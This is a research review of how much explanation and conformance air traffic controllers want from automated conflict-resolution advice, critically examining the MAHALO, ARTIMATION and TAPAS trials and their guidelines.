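Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. The best support comes from Sweden, where controllers generally accepted personal advice as given in both conflicts. But designers usually have to choose between personal and optimised advice, and the results favour neither. Controllers agreed significantly more with personal advice in one conflict and with optimised advice in another, and there was no significant difference in the remaining two.

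The CORDIS summary is more accurate. It says that conformance affected controllers' responses, "but not in a uniform direction". MUFASA is still the better evidence for conformance because it replayed controllers' own solutions, so it didn't need a model of their style. MAHALO also shows that the benefit is hard to reproduce when software has to infer the style from a few dozen examples. In work cited by the survey, Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts from two controllers to train two personal models, which could only predict turns.

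Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, go further than the experimental paper. They write that the greatest benefit came from highly conformal advice with low transparency, and that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. This conclusion rests partly on a four-box diagram that the project used from the start, which describes conformal automation as "doing the right thing" and non-conformal automation as "doing a strange thing".

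The wording treats familiar advice as correct advice, although controllers make mistakes too. The controller also has to find out whether the system is doing the right thing, and a display of the constraints is one way to do that. The trials could not show what happens when the advice is wrong and the controller has no such display. MAHALO had also planned to examine degraded operation and traffic complexity, but the published trials varied only the advice and the display.

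Elsewhere, Westin and colleagues argue for a more defensible aim for transparency, which is to help the operator make an informed decision about whether a solution suits the situation. They write that better understanding need not produce more agreement. By that standard, a controller who read "10.5 miles" and reduced it to 7 had used the display successfully, even though the experiment counted the change as a less favourable response.

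### The guidelines and an adjustable separation margin

Cocchioni and colleagues drew twenty guidelines from the results, the controllers' comments and discussions at two workshops. Among other things, they recommend that developers collect far more data from each controller before building a personal model, and expect some controllers to care which aircraft moves while others do not. They also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, and letting controllers adjust or reject it. Controllers in the trials generally appreciated that freedom, and the team thinks it is worth a slight loss of performance when someone alters an optimised solution.

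Other guidelines are hard to reconcile with the results. According to one, advice based on the group's preferences brings no added benefit, yet Swedish controllers in the 134-degree conflict agreed with such advice significantly more than with optimised advice. According to another, a personalised system does not need high transparency. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) wrote a revised set with the ARTIMATION project, which they presented to European regulators. The revised set omits the first of these guidelines and softens the second.

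The original guidelines on transparency are sensible, though based more on judgement than on evidence. They recommend explanations mainly when the software and the controller disagree or when the controller does not understand the advice. They suggest that when time is short, a controller may need to see only the resulting separation. At other times, controllers should be able to ask the system for more information, such as why it made a proposal. The guidelines also warn against making imitation the main objective. Software should look for better solutions, take individual preferences into account where it can, and explain any advice that goes against them. MAHALO did not test explanations of that kind.

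The most practical proposal is to personalise the separation margin. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers could set certain parameters of a system that otherwise optimises, and they consider this one the most promising. A controller might set the target CPA to 7 miles and let the software choose which aircraft to turn and in which direction. In the 68-degree conflict, with both aircraft 40 miles from the crossing point, this would require a turn of 18 degrees, compared with 28 degrees for the Swedish target of 10.7 miles.

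This would avoid most of the problems that the personal models caused. Nobody would need to record hundreds of conflicts, because the controller could enter the target separation, which was already one of the two settings that MAHALO's learning program adjusted. The proposal also fits what controllers did in the trials. When they nudged an advisory, they kept the aircraft and the direction of the turn and changed the margin. The controller would also know part of the reason for the advice, as with the adjustable weight in Zou and colleagues' algorithm.

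The team did not test this setting, however, and it would probably cause some problems. The software would have to keep it above the legal minimum separation, to allow for wind and late turns. Most of MAHALO's controllers varied the separation they achieved even when the same conflict was repeated, so a fixed setting might annoy the person who chose it. Two controllers working the same sector might also want different margins. Above all, the setting would not help a controller who objects to the choice of aircraft.

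Guleria and colleagues came closest to testing the general idea. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* reports that they gave controllers conformal advice, advice that minimised travel time, and a compromise between the two. The software found the compromise by scoring a range of solutions for conformance and efficiency and choosing the one with the highest weighted total. Controllers liked the conformal advice best and the compromise almost as much, and they accepted the purely efficient advice less often. This result is encouraging for any scheme that moves optimised advice part of the way towards the controller's preferences.

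It may not work for everyone. An earlier study by the same group compared two controllers. The less experienced one sometimes adopted a colleague's solution because it looked more efficient. The other, who was very consistent, accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own.

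## The ARTIMATION comparison of three levels of visual explanation

MAHALO's fullest display described the software's solution and gave its target CPA, but didn't explain why the software chose it. ARTIMATION, another European project, tried to show more of the software's reasoning. It compared a map of the routes a program had tried, a storyboard of the program's solution, and a display of the solution alone. All the experienced controllers preferred the solution alone. Students rated every display higher than the experts did, but most also preferred the solution alone.

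This is good evidence that experienced controllers did not want these two explanations on a radar screen. It is much weaker evidence against explanations in general, because both displays were crowded and the participants had little time to learn them.

### How the program finds a solution

The program is a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of candidate solutions and improves it by selection, recombination and random change. Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe the steps in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*.

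Each candidate contains a route for every aircraft in the conflict. Some routes are unchanged, while others include a detour, in which the aircraft turns off its route at one point and turns back toward it at another. The program scores each candidate on how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft fly, and how many instructions the controller has to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus some weaker ones so that the search does not converge too early on one kind of solution.

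The program then makes new candidates from the ones it kept. It can combine two of them, for example by taking aircraft A's route from one and B's from the other, or change one at random, perhaps by moving a turning point a few miles. It scores the results and repeats the process. Hurter and colleagues illustrate this with a run of 1,000 rounds on a 50-aircraft conflict. The method usually finds a good solution but does not guarantee the best one.

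Which solution is best also depends on the three criteria. Aircraft A and B in the first example are 80 miles from their crossing point. Suppose each has another 80 miles to fly after it. If A turns right by 10 degrees and turns back halfway, the aircraft pass almost 10 miles apart and A flies about 2.5 miles farther. If both do the same with 5-degree turns, they pass equally far apart and each flies about 0.6 miles farther. Sharing the detour halves the total extra distance but doubles the number of instructions, so a program that counts instructions may well turn only one aircraft.

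The experts noticed this tendency and said they would often intervene with several flights to avoid penalising one too heavily, whereas the program tended to move fewer aircraft. They were also unsure which criteria the program used.

### Three displays of the same search

The researchers call the display that shows only the solution the "black box". In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) describe an example with two flights. RYR448 turns at two numbered points and then rejoins its route, while ROT128 continues unchanged. A yellow label shows the smallest distance between them, 7.2 miles. The label turns orange if the distance is less than 7 miles.

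The "black box" display is more informative than its name suggests. It gives no reasons, but it shows the whole manoeuvre and the resulting separation, which MAHALO put into words only on its most transparent display. ARTIMATION therefore compared its explanations with a fairly informative baseline, so the results do not show that controllers would be satisfied with a bare instruction to turn.

The heat map also shows the routes that the program explored. The software blurs each route slightly and adds them together, so places where many routes ran form a coloured area. Green marks changes of route that keep the aircraft more than 7 miles apart, and red marks changes that do not. In an example with three aircraft, the controller can see that AFR3218 may stay on its route or turn left, while KLM1258 and EZY208 must both turn left. The point where an aircraft's green area changes to red shows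 how long the controller can wait before turning it. Where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass safely only if the other one turns far enough.

The heat map comes close to an ecological display, since it shows which actions are possible. Unlike the solution space diagram, it covers several aircraft at once and can show that one route depends on another. But it includes only routes the program tried, minus some that the designers filtered out as less relevant, so an uncoloured area is not necessarily unsafe. The blurring also makes the edges approximate. Some of the red routes are legal, because the colour changes at 7 miles and the usual minimum is 5.

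The storyboard is a series of pictures showing where each aircraft will be as the controller gives each instruction. It can also show a workable but less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which is what the controller would have to do after waiting as long as possible. Of the three displays, the storyboard comes closest to giving a reason for the program's choice, because the controller can compare that choice with a worse one.

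Hurter and colleagues distinguish between describing how a system works, enabling users to predict what it will do, and enabling them to correct it when it is wrong. They intend their displays only to describe how the program works and do not claim to have explained it fully.

### The experiment in Toulouse

The team tested the displays with 21 participants at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's tests took place between July and October 2022. The main paper's abstract lists ten experts and eleven students, but its method section and interview results list eleven experts and ten students. Cartocci and colleagues also give eleven and ten, which is almost certainly right.

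Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The experts' average age was 41, they had an average of 15 years of experience, and all but two had worked en route. The students' average age was 22, and they were about to leave for their first control centres.

The researchers built ten scenarios from traffic recorded in 2016, set in a fictitious sector that the school uses for training. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft to them or changing the surrounding traffic, and three controllers checked the difficulty levels. Each participant worked through three conflicts with each display, the first as a warm-up. The researchers varied the order of the displays and the pairing of displays with scenarios.

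Every conflict followed the same sequence:

1. The participant watched a 45-second video of the traffic.
2. The display appeared for up to 60 seconds, and the participant could move on after 30.
3. The participant drew the solution they wanted to use.
4. The participant filled in a questionnaire.

After each conflict, participants rated how easy the solution was to understand and how well they understood why the program had generated it. They also said whether they agreed with it. After finishing with each display, they rated it for ease of use, trust, awareness of the situation, effect on their work, and "acceptability", which combined liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future.

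Acceptability in this sense is an opinion about a tool, whereas MUFASA and MAHALO measured acceptance by recording what controllers did with each advisory. The drawings could have provided a similar measure, because a participant who redrew the program's solution had in effect accepted it. However, the published results consist of opinions and brain recordings, and Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge the lack of behavioural measures as a limitation.

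### What participants understood and preferred

Participants reported understanding the solution alone better than the storyboard (p = .030). The other differences in understanding between displays were not significant.

| | Solution alone | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' understanding of how the program reached its advice, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students' understanding of how the program reached its advice, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
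| Experts who preferred the display | 11 of 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Students who preferred the display | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Participants scored higher on understanding when they saw less of the program's reasoning, partly because the researchers merged the two questions about understanding before running the test. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the first nine experts, gives the answers separately. In easy conflicts, the experts rated the solution alone 4.56 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.67 for the heat map and 3.56 for the storyboard. On understanding why the program had generated the solution, the three displays scored 4.33, 4.33 and 4.22. In hard conflicts, all three scored 3.44 on that second question.

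The solution alone was therefore easier to read. The explanations were meant to convey the program's reasons, but they made almost no difference to how well these experts thought they understood those reasons. The researchers did not test whether the experts were right, and some may have inferred a plausible reason from the route alone without knowing whether it was the program's. Berning, who asked questions with right and wrong answers, found that showing more of the algorithm's reasoning helped.

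The solution alone was also more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) and the storyboard (p < .001). These differences came mostly from the experts, since the students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. With so many measures, the p-values just under .05 deserve some caution. The evidence for the experts' preference is much stronger, because all eleven chose the solution alone, which would happen about once in 177,000 tries if they picked among the three displays at random.

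The preference was close to unanimous, though the two publications count it slightly differently. Eight of the first nine experts preferred the solution alone in the 2022 report, whereas all eleven did in the later paper. One of the eleven also liked the idea of the heat map, so the researchers may have classified that person differently the second time.

Trust did not differ significantly between displays. In the 2022 report, Hurter and colleagues concluded that more explanation increased trust and situational awareness. They based this on nine people, whose average trust was 2.89 for the solution alone, 3.22 for the heat map and 3.11 for the storyboard. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and the full sample gives no good reason to think the explanations increased trust. In the interviews, experts said they were not confident with any of the displays, though they had received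 little training. CORDIS describes the outcome as "partial trust".

### Why students were more accepting

Students rated the tools higher than experts did on nearly every measure. They said they understood the solutions better (p = .018), trusted them more (p = .009) and found the displays more acceptable (p < .001). They also agreed with the program's solutions more often, especially when using the heat map.

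The students also gave higher ratings to the solution alone, so this does not mean that the explanations worked for them. Hurter and colleagues write in one place that students generally favoured the heat map, but by their own count only three of the ten did.

The interviews suggest a different reason. Experts tended to judge the program's solution by whether it was better than their own, while students treated the two as equals. Hurter and colleagues see the experts as biased towards the tools they already use, which is probably partly right. But experts also have better grounds for thinking their solution is good, and may notice drawbacks that a student would miss.

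The students' openness also had a disadvantage. Students most often said that they doubted their own solution when the program's differed. That doubt may be useful when the program is right, but when it is wrong, the people most willing to accept its advice may also be the least able to catch the mistake. The published accounts describe no trials with deliberately faulty advice, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether either explanation would help people catch such mistakes.

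### The brain recordings

The participants wore a headset with eight electrodes, and some of the recordings seem to contradict what the experts said. The researchers used them to calculate an approach-withdrawal index, which is supposed to show whether a person feels drawn to something or inclined to avoid it. It comes from a theory that the left front of the brain is more involved in approaching attractive things and the right front in withdrawing from unpleasant ones. The calculation uses alpha waves, a slow rhythm that generally weakens where the brain is more active:

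approach-withdrawal index = alpha activity at the right front − alpha activity at the left front

A higher value means relatively more activity on the left, which the researchers interpret as greater acceptance. They adjusted the alpha range for each participant after measuring that person's rhythm at rest with eyes closed.

Students' values were highest with the heat map, but not significantly higher than with the solution alone (p = .1) or the storyboard (p = .07). Experts' values were higher with the storyboard than with the solution alone, but this difference was not significant either (p = .088). Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index measures an immediate reaction, while the questionnaires reflect habit and longer thought about using the tool at work. They think the experts' immediate reaction may mean that experts could come to accept the storyboard.

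These trends are too weak to outweigh a unanimous stated preference, since they might be chance and they point to different displays in the two groups. Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because a colourful or unfamiliar picture might attract someone who would still find it useless in a busy sector. A controller's considered view of how a display would affect the work is more relevant than a first reaction when deciding what to put on a radar screen.

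CORDIS's *Catching up with ARTIMATION* reports that the team kept analysing the data after the project ended. In the 2026 analysis, which leaves out the storyboard, Cartocci and colleagues report two significant results in favour of the heat map. Participants were more willing to use it than the solution alone (p = .048), and their brain recordings indicated less mental workload with it (p = .034).

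The first of these results conflicts directly with the 2024 paper. The solution alone comes out ahead in one analysis and the heat map in the other, although both analyses combine the same two questions, about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool, and the participants match in number, age and sex. Cartocci and colleagues describe one test conflict per display and the earlier paper describes two, but participants answered these questions only once per display, so this difference should not reverse the result.

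The direction reported earlier is more credible. The first nine experts rated their desire to use the solution alone at 3.22 on average, compared with 2.33 for the heat map. When asked, most participants in both groups preferred the solution alone, and Cartocci and colleagues themselves report that the experts favoured it in the interviews.

The workload result may be real, since seeing the safe areas may have spared participants some mental work. The measure divides theta waves at the front of the brain, which tend to increase with mental effort, by alpha waves further back, which tend to decrease. But the difference was small compared with the differences between people. Participants also had at least 30 seconds to look at a single conflict and nothing else to do, so we can't conclude that seeing the safe areas would reduce effort for a controller who has twenty other aircraft to watch.

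### Time, clutter and doubt

The experts' most common objection was that the explanations took too long to understand. One said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". When shown only the solution, the experts could see at a glance what it required, but they had to study the heat map and the storyboard. Many worried that checking a proposal against its explanation would add to their workload and draw their attention away from the rest of the sector.

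The controllers also objected to how the explanations looked. The heat map's coloured areas covered information on the radar screen and made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. Controllers particularly disliked the red, because on their screens it means that something needs immediate action. They thought the storyboard would need a second screen. Design changes could fix some of these problems, for example using different colours or highlighting the pair in conflict.

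Other objections concerned the advice itself. Most controllers thought the program's solutions were good, but said they had to think twice when a solution differed from their own. One was reluctant to accept any solution he had not devised, because if something went wrong he might be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly. A clearer picture of the program's search would not necessarily reassure him, because he still would not have worked out the plan himself.

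The participants who liked the heat map did so partly because it did not push them towards one answer. They could use it to find their own solution or to allow for bad weather that the program had ignored. One controller found a green area easier to remember than a figure in degrees. As in the experiment by Borst and colleagues, seeing the alternatives encouraged people to look beyond the recommended solution.

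The explanations also seemed least suitable for conflicts among three or more aircraft, where the program could help most. Four of the first nine experts saw no use for its advice in conflicts between two aircraft, but thought the solution alone could help with three or more. Participants expected the heat map and the storyboard to be less practical in these larger conflicts. Each extra aircraft adds its own coloured areas to the heat map.

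### How far the setting explains the result

The experiment may have put the explanations at a disadvantage. The display that showed only the solution resembled tools the controllers already knew, while the heat map and the storyboard were new to them. Participants had only a short training session and one warm-up conflict per display. Hurter and colleagues admit that their explanations were dense and that people might need longer to learn them.

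Other features of the experiment should have made the explanations easier to use. Participants watched a video instead of controlling live traffic, so they had no pilots to answer and no other conflicts to look for, and they had up to a minute to study each display. If experienced controllers found the explanations too slow under these conditions, they would probably find them even slower in a real sector. More practice might make up for that, but the experiment was too short to show whether it would.

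The three displays also differed in how they presented information, as well as in how much they explained. The heat map added colour over the radar picture, and the storyboard replaced one picture with several. The experiment therefore compared three particular designs, and participants might have responded very differently to a short sentence giving the extra miles flown by each aircraft.

Hurter and colleagues' conclusion leaves room for ecological interface design. They advise against explanations for tasks under time pressure, but recommend visuals that help controllers form their own mental picture of the problem. They would keep explanations for training and for less urgent work such as planning. The heat map was partly an attempt at such a visual, and its reception suggests that showing possible actions is not enough if controllers cannot read them quickly.

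### The joint conclusions with MAHALO

The revised guidelines by Cocchioni and colleagues draw on both projects and repeat MAHALO's conclusion that conformal advice with low transparency brought the greatest benefit.

ARTIMATION supports this only in part. Its experts preferred the simplest display, but the experiment did not vary conformance. Participants drew their own solutions only after seeing the program's, which may have influenced them, so the researchers could not tell which advice had matched each participant's style. Cocchioni and colleagues also write that both projects established the benefits of personalisation. ARTIMATION's support for this comes from interviews, in which controllers said they were uneasy with unfamiliar solutions and one hoped for software that would adapt to each person's way of working.

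ARTIMATION's results do not support another guideline, that more transparency improves understanding of the system, its output and the situation. Participants gave their highest ratings for understanding to the display with the least explanation. The guideline may still hold for better displays.

The revised guidelines also recommend transparency for tasks without tight time limits. This is hard to combine with the advice to explain disagreements, because disagreements in en-route control often arise when time is short. For example, a controller who was about to turn aircraft B and is advised to turn aircraft A has to choose while the two are converging.

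As a compromise, many participants in ARTIMATION suggested making the tools available on request, so that the screen would stay clear until the controller wanted help. The experiment did not test this, and it would work only if controllers could read the explanation in the time they had. Even participants who liked the heat map said it took longer to analyse in complex conflicts, which is when they would be most likely to ask for it.

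## The TAPAS simulations on an operational control platform

In TAPAS, a European project that ended in November 2022, controllers directed simulated traffic on SACTA, the platform Spain's controllers use at work, whereas ARTIMATION's participants judged explanations while watching videos of traffic. The TAPAS software proposed solutions to conflicts and, in some runs, implemented them itself. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that controllers tended to accept a solution unlike their own if it solved the conflict. The controllers wanted to see what a solution would do and had little interest in further explanation.

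Their comments help show what the screen should include, but they are poor evidence that the display made anyone more willing to accept unfamiliar advice. The researchers report no runs without the display and relied mainly on observation, questionnaires and discussion.

### How the software finds a solution

Every 30 seconds, SACTA sends the software new radar tracks and flight plans. The software projects each aircraft's path ten minutes ahead and checks for pairs that will lose separation. According to *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022), the projection follows the flight plan if the aircraft is flying close to it, and otherwise assumes that the aircraft will hold its present course. The software can therefore detect a conflict caused by a planned turn, which Westin's solution space diagram would miss. For a climbing aircraft, though,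 it projects the path only to the next flight level. A climb of 1,000 feet takes about a minute at the rate the researchers assumed.

The part that solves conflicts uses reinforcement learning, which includes the Q-learning used in MAHALO. It treats each flight as a separate decision-maker, or agent, with 32 possible actions. An agent can climb or descend one level, turn 10 or 20 degrees to either side, change speed by 7 knots, fly direct to one of the next four waypoints, or continue unchanged. For turns and speed changes, it also chooses a duration between 30 seconds and three minutes.

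The agents have to cooperate, because a turn that solves one conflict can cause another. They all use the same learned policy, and each one takes into account the flights it is in conflict with and the geometry at the closest point of approach (CPA). The program calculates how much weight to give each of these flights.

The program is scored only through penalties. It loses 10 points for each alert (a conflict expected almost immediately), 5 for each loss of separation and 1 for any change of speed. It also loses points for turning, climbing or descending, and for straying from the point where the aircraft should leave the sector. Because the score does not reward solutions for resembling a controller's, the advice was closest to MAHALO's optimised kind, and controllers were likely to find some of it strange.

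The researchers trained the program on traffic recorded near Barcelona in 2019. Before the trials with controllers, the best version, trained on 36 scenarios, resolved 90% of the conflicts in six new ones and added an average of 0.35 miles to the routes it changed. Another version, trained on 30 scenarios at once, resolved 96% of conflicts in training but only 37.5% in the test. Six scenarios are too few for a precise success rate. Even at 90%, one conflict in ten would remain, so a controller would have to check every solution.

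### What the controllers saw

A table listed the aircraft in each conflict, their altitudes, the separation minimum at risk, and when the conflict would begin, reach its closest point of approach (CPA) and end. It also showed any earlier conflict or instruction that had led to the conflict. Controllers could hide the columns they did not need.

Red bars showed a severity score that combined the aircraft's closing speed and the share of the required separation that would remain. Two conflicts might both have a predicted CPA of 4 miles, or 80% of the minimum. If one pair of aircraft were on nearly parallel courses and the other were meeting head-on at 480 knots each, the head-on pair would be closing at 16 miles a minute and would look more severe.

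A second table ranked the instructions the controller could give each aircraft. Vouros and colleagues write that the system could report the consequences of an instruction, including extra miles, deviation from the planned course and exit point, and any new conflicts.

The display did not explain how the program reached its ranking. A partial exception was a map of the weights the program gave to neighbouring aircraft, which the system could provide when one flight was in several conflicts, but Valle and colleagues do not mention it when describing the display used in the trials.

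Even so, the consequences revealed part of the program's reasoning, because they included extra miles and deviation at the exit point, which the program had been penalized for in training. The controller could not see how the program weighed these penalties, or that it applied a fixed penalty to any change of speed. Valle and colleagues say the instructions were ranked by how likely they were to solve the conflict. But the program had also learned to avoid turns and changes of speed, so a lower-ranked instruction may have been just as safe.

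### Why the designers left out the reasoning

Vouros and colleagues began by asking controllers what they needed. The controllers wanted information about the conflict, the proposed actions, the main factors behind those actions and any departure from the flight plan. The researchers reasoned that controllers have little or no time to explore detailed explanations while resolving a conflict. They therefore adopted the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker is relevant, clear and brief, and gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. They feared that the workload added by constant detail would outweigh its benefit, so they let controllers ask for more when they wanted it.

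The team had also learned from its first prototype, which did explain its decisions. That prototype was for flow managers, who look a day ahead for hotspots, the times and places where too many flights are due to enter a sector. The software counted demand above 110% of a sector's capacity as a hotspot, and removed hotspots by delaying flights on the ground or limiting their cruising level.

Each flight was again an agent. At every 10-minute step of a simulated day, it could add up to 10 minutes to its own delay, within a set maximum. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how well each possible action will turn out, chose how much to add. People cannot easily read the network's reasoning from its internal numbers, so the researchers trained a second program to imitate its decisions with a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can follow.

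The tree supplied arguments for each decision and counterarguments for the alternative. For example, an argument for delaying a flight might be that it would enter a crowded sector at the busiest time, and a counterargument that it already had a long delay. The accuracy of these reasons depends on how closely the tree imitates the network. If the two reach the same decision in different ways, the user gets a clear but incorrect explanation of how the network reached it.

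In a three-day trial, flow managers found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access. They said they would not consult the step-by-step history of a solution during operations, although it might help in training and certification. They wanted to see the effect on each sector, with totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They also wanted assurance that the program did not favour any airline or country.

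| | Flow management | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | A day | Ten minutes at most |
| Account of the program's reasoning | Arguments for and against each decision | Almost none |
| What users wanted to see | Effects on each sector, traceable to individual flights | One solution, the resulting separation and the return to the route |
| View of software that acts by itself | Feasible | Divided |

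Valle and colleagues conclude that the right amount of explanation depends on how much time the user has. This is sensible, but the two trials do not establish it, because they also differed in their users, software, displays and the danger of a mistake. The flow managers had far more time than the controllers and still did not want most of the detail, so time pressure cannot be the only reason people ignore explanations.

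The project's public statements emphasised explanation more than the controllers did. After the flow-management trial, SESAR JU, the partnership that runs Europe's air traffic research programme, announced that explainability was a key element in developing trust. *TAPAS*, its summary of the whole project, states that controllers need a deeper understanding of the software's solutions than operators in less critical work do. This fits the trials if "understanding" means knowing what a solution will do, but not if it means knowing how the program chose it.

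### Three days on two Madrid sectors

The conflict-resolution trial took place several months after the flow-management one and also lasted three days. It simulated two sectors above 34,500 feet, Domingo upper and Toledo upper, one at a time. SACTA's simulator replayed traffic from three days in June and July 2019, while a pseudo-pilot answered for the aircraft. The controllers worked without the planning colleague who normally assists them.

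They came from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service, and knew the airspace. According to CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, trainers and industry representatives also tested the project's simulations. Valle and colleagues do not give the number of participants or any questionnaire scores.

The simulations covered three levels of automation. At levels 1 and 2, the controller starts every action, with more support from the software at level 2. At level 3, the software carries out its own decisions and the controller monitors it.

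Controllers quickly learned to use the display and said they needed little or no extra training. They found the alerts and proposed actions very useful, but the separate drawing of the conflict showed nothing they could not see on the radar screen. They welcomed the team's decision to move the tables from a second screen to the radar screen. They also wanted more colour to draw attention to urgent conflicts, whereas ARTIMATION's controllers had objected to colour that covered the traffic.

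Most of the columns were unnecessary. Controllers said they mainly needed to know which aircraft were involved, how soon the conflict would occur, how close the aircraft would come, what the best solution was, and when the aircraft should return to its flight plan. They preferred to see one solution by default, with the option of looking for others.

Whether a solution works can depend on how the aircraft returns to its flight plan. Suppose that aircraft A and B are again ten minutes from their crossing point at 480 knots, and the software turns A right by 20 degrees for three minutes. If A then resumes its easterly heading, the aircraft will pass 6.8 miles apart. If A instead turns back at the same angle, rejoins its route and continues east, they will pass only about 2 miles apart, and the controller will have to resolve the conflict again. An instruction that omits the return is therefore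 incomplete, and Valle and colleagues list incomplete solutions among the things that may reduce trust.

Controllers also complained about the solutions themselves, saying that the software should respect each aircraft's maximum altitude and follow basic rules, such as descending a flight that is due to descend anyway. Vouros and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method ignored differences in what aircraft can do. An explanation might have helped a controller spot this weakness sooner, but fixing it requires better software.

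### Accepting unfamiliar solutions

Controllers tended to accept instructions they disagreed with, as long as these solved the conflict. This suggests that experienced controllers do not insist on their own way of working, and fits the idea that they can accept a strange solution once they see that it will work.

Without a comparison, however, the trial cannot show that the display led controllers to accept the solutions, since they might have accepted the same ones from a bare instruction. Valle and colleagues report no acceptance rate, so "tended to accept" could describe a result better or worse than MUFASA's for non-conformal advice. They also do not report recording the controllers' own solutions beforehand, which would have shown how unfamiliar the advice was.

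Valle and colleagues combine solutions the software proposed with those it carried out automatically at level 3. A controller who leaves in place an instruction the software has already issued has not necessarily made the same judgement as one who chooses to issue it.

The evidence against further explanation is also indirect. Most controllers said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because they could rely on their own expertise and often had very little time. But they had not worked with a version that gave reasons, so they were guessing how they would have used one. Their guess is somewhat more credible because ARTIMATION's experts, who had seen explanations, still preferred the simplest display.

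Discussions after a simulation are much better at finding faults in a design than at measuring how much a display changes decisions, which requires counts and a comparison. A controller who says that the software sent an aircraft above its ceiling has identified a real problem, even if nobody else noticed it. *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers* (Papadopoulos, Bastas and colleagues, 2024) reports that controllers validated the system's transparency in simulation, which can only mean that they judged the information sufficient.

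Another European trial used a stronger design. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that eight controllers with more than ten years' experience each worked with a tool that only detected conflicts, then with two versions that also gave advice. One version had learned from controllers' decisions, and the other followed expert judgement. Comparing the tools can show what the advice adds, but testing the effect of an explanation would require another version that gives the same advice without explaining it.

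CORDIS describes TAPAS as early-stage research that fully reached only the first level and part of the second on the technology readiness scale, which measures how mature a technology is. Valle and colleagues call for further research with more extensive measures of human performance.

### When the software acts alone

Controllers considered levels 1 and 2 workable but were divided on level 3. Many of their doubts were about the long term. If the software solved nearly every conflict, controllers would lose the skills they would need when it failed. They wanted the software to warn them when it malfunctioned and said they would need enough training to take back control.

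The researchers tested this by making the prototype malfunction at level 3. In every run, the controller noticed and solved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues had expected this because the participants were well trained.

The result is reassuring about that week but provides little evidence about the controllers' long-term worry, because they had been solving conflicts themselves until the trial began and their skills were fresh. Valle and colleagues do not describe the malfunctions or say how many runs there were. They write that controllers solved the "remaining" conflicts, which suggests that the software stopped working partway through. That kind of failure is easier to notice than the one in Wickens's experiments, where a plausible instruction created a new conflict.

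### Whether trust comes from experience

Valle and colleagues conclude that users need to trust the system more than they need explanations, and that trust comes from using it and seeing it work. Their best example is CASA, the program that Europe's flow managers already use to assign delays. Its calculations are a "black box" to them, but they trust it because it resolves the imbalances.

CASA shows that people can come to trust software whose workings they cannot see, but nobody compared flow managers who understood CASA with others who did not, so explanation may still add something. Flow managers also work a day ahead, when there is usually time to correct a poor decision. Even so, they asked for a guarantee that the new program would treat airlines and countries fairly, and they wanted to know the rules behind its calculations, though they were content not to follow each one.

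The trial was too short to test the claim about experience. Researchers would need to follow controllers for months and compare reliable software with less reliable software, with and without explanations. Valle and colleagues also write that trust takes a long time to build and that one bad failure can quickly destroy it. This is plausible, but three days of simulation could not have shown it. Users appreciated explanations during training and stopped consulting them once they understood the program's approach, so explanations may have contributed to the trust that Valle and colleagues attribute to experience.

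Experience can also lead controllers to trust the software more than they should. If a controller has used 300 advisories without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be far too high in a busy sector. A good record is also weak evidence of how the software handles unusual traffic, where the controller most needs to know whether to trust a particular solution.

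### Consequences instead of reasons

The more useful part of the argument is that users benefit more from seeing a solution's impact before deciding than from an explanation. In CORDIS's account, José Manuel Cordero, the project's coordinator, compares the problem to chess. He says some moves need no explanation and others need a few words, but beyond a certain point a full explanation becomes too complex to help.

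In the example with aircraft A and B, a reason taken from the program might be that turning A scored better than turning B under the weights it had learned. A consequence would be that A passes 6.8 miles behind B and creates no new conflict. The controller can check the consequence against the radar picture in a few seconds, and is responsible for that outcome. Describing the consequence also stays useful if the designers replace the learning program with a completely different one.

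Showing the consequences of more than one option can give controllers a reason for the advisory, as in the "trade-off" explanations that Westin suggested. This may be enough explanation for most conflicts. But controllers who want a single solution by default will not normally see the comparison, so the display would have to add a short note about the next-best option or show it on request.

Showing only the consequences of the advice can hide an error in the data, because the advice and its consequences come from the same forecast and can both look sound. The solution space diagram has the same weakness. To catch such an error, the controller needs to know what the software assumed. Vouros and colleagues included one such assumption, whether the software had projected the aircraft along its flight plan or its present course. A controller who has just cleared B to leave its planned route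 could tell from this that the forecast was out of date.

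## What controllers say when they watch automated agents and judge prototype displays

Counting acceptances can show that a controller rejected an advisory, but not why. In several recent studies, controllers watched software direct traffic or looked at a prototype display and said what they thought. The most informative study comes from Project Bluebird, a collaboration between the British air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-screen markings helped controllers follow two automated agents and diagnose their mistakes. The controllers judged both agents by the standards of good controlling and often found that they fell short.

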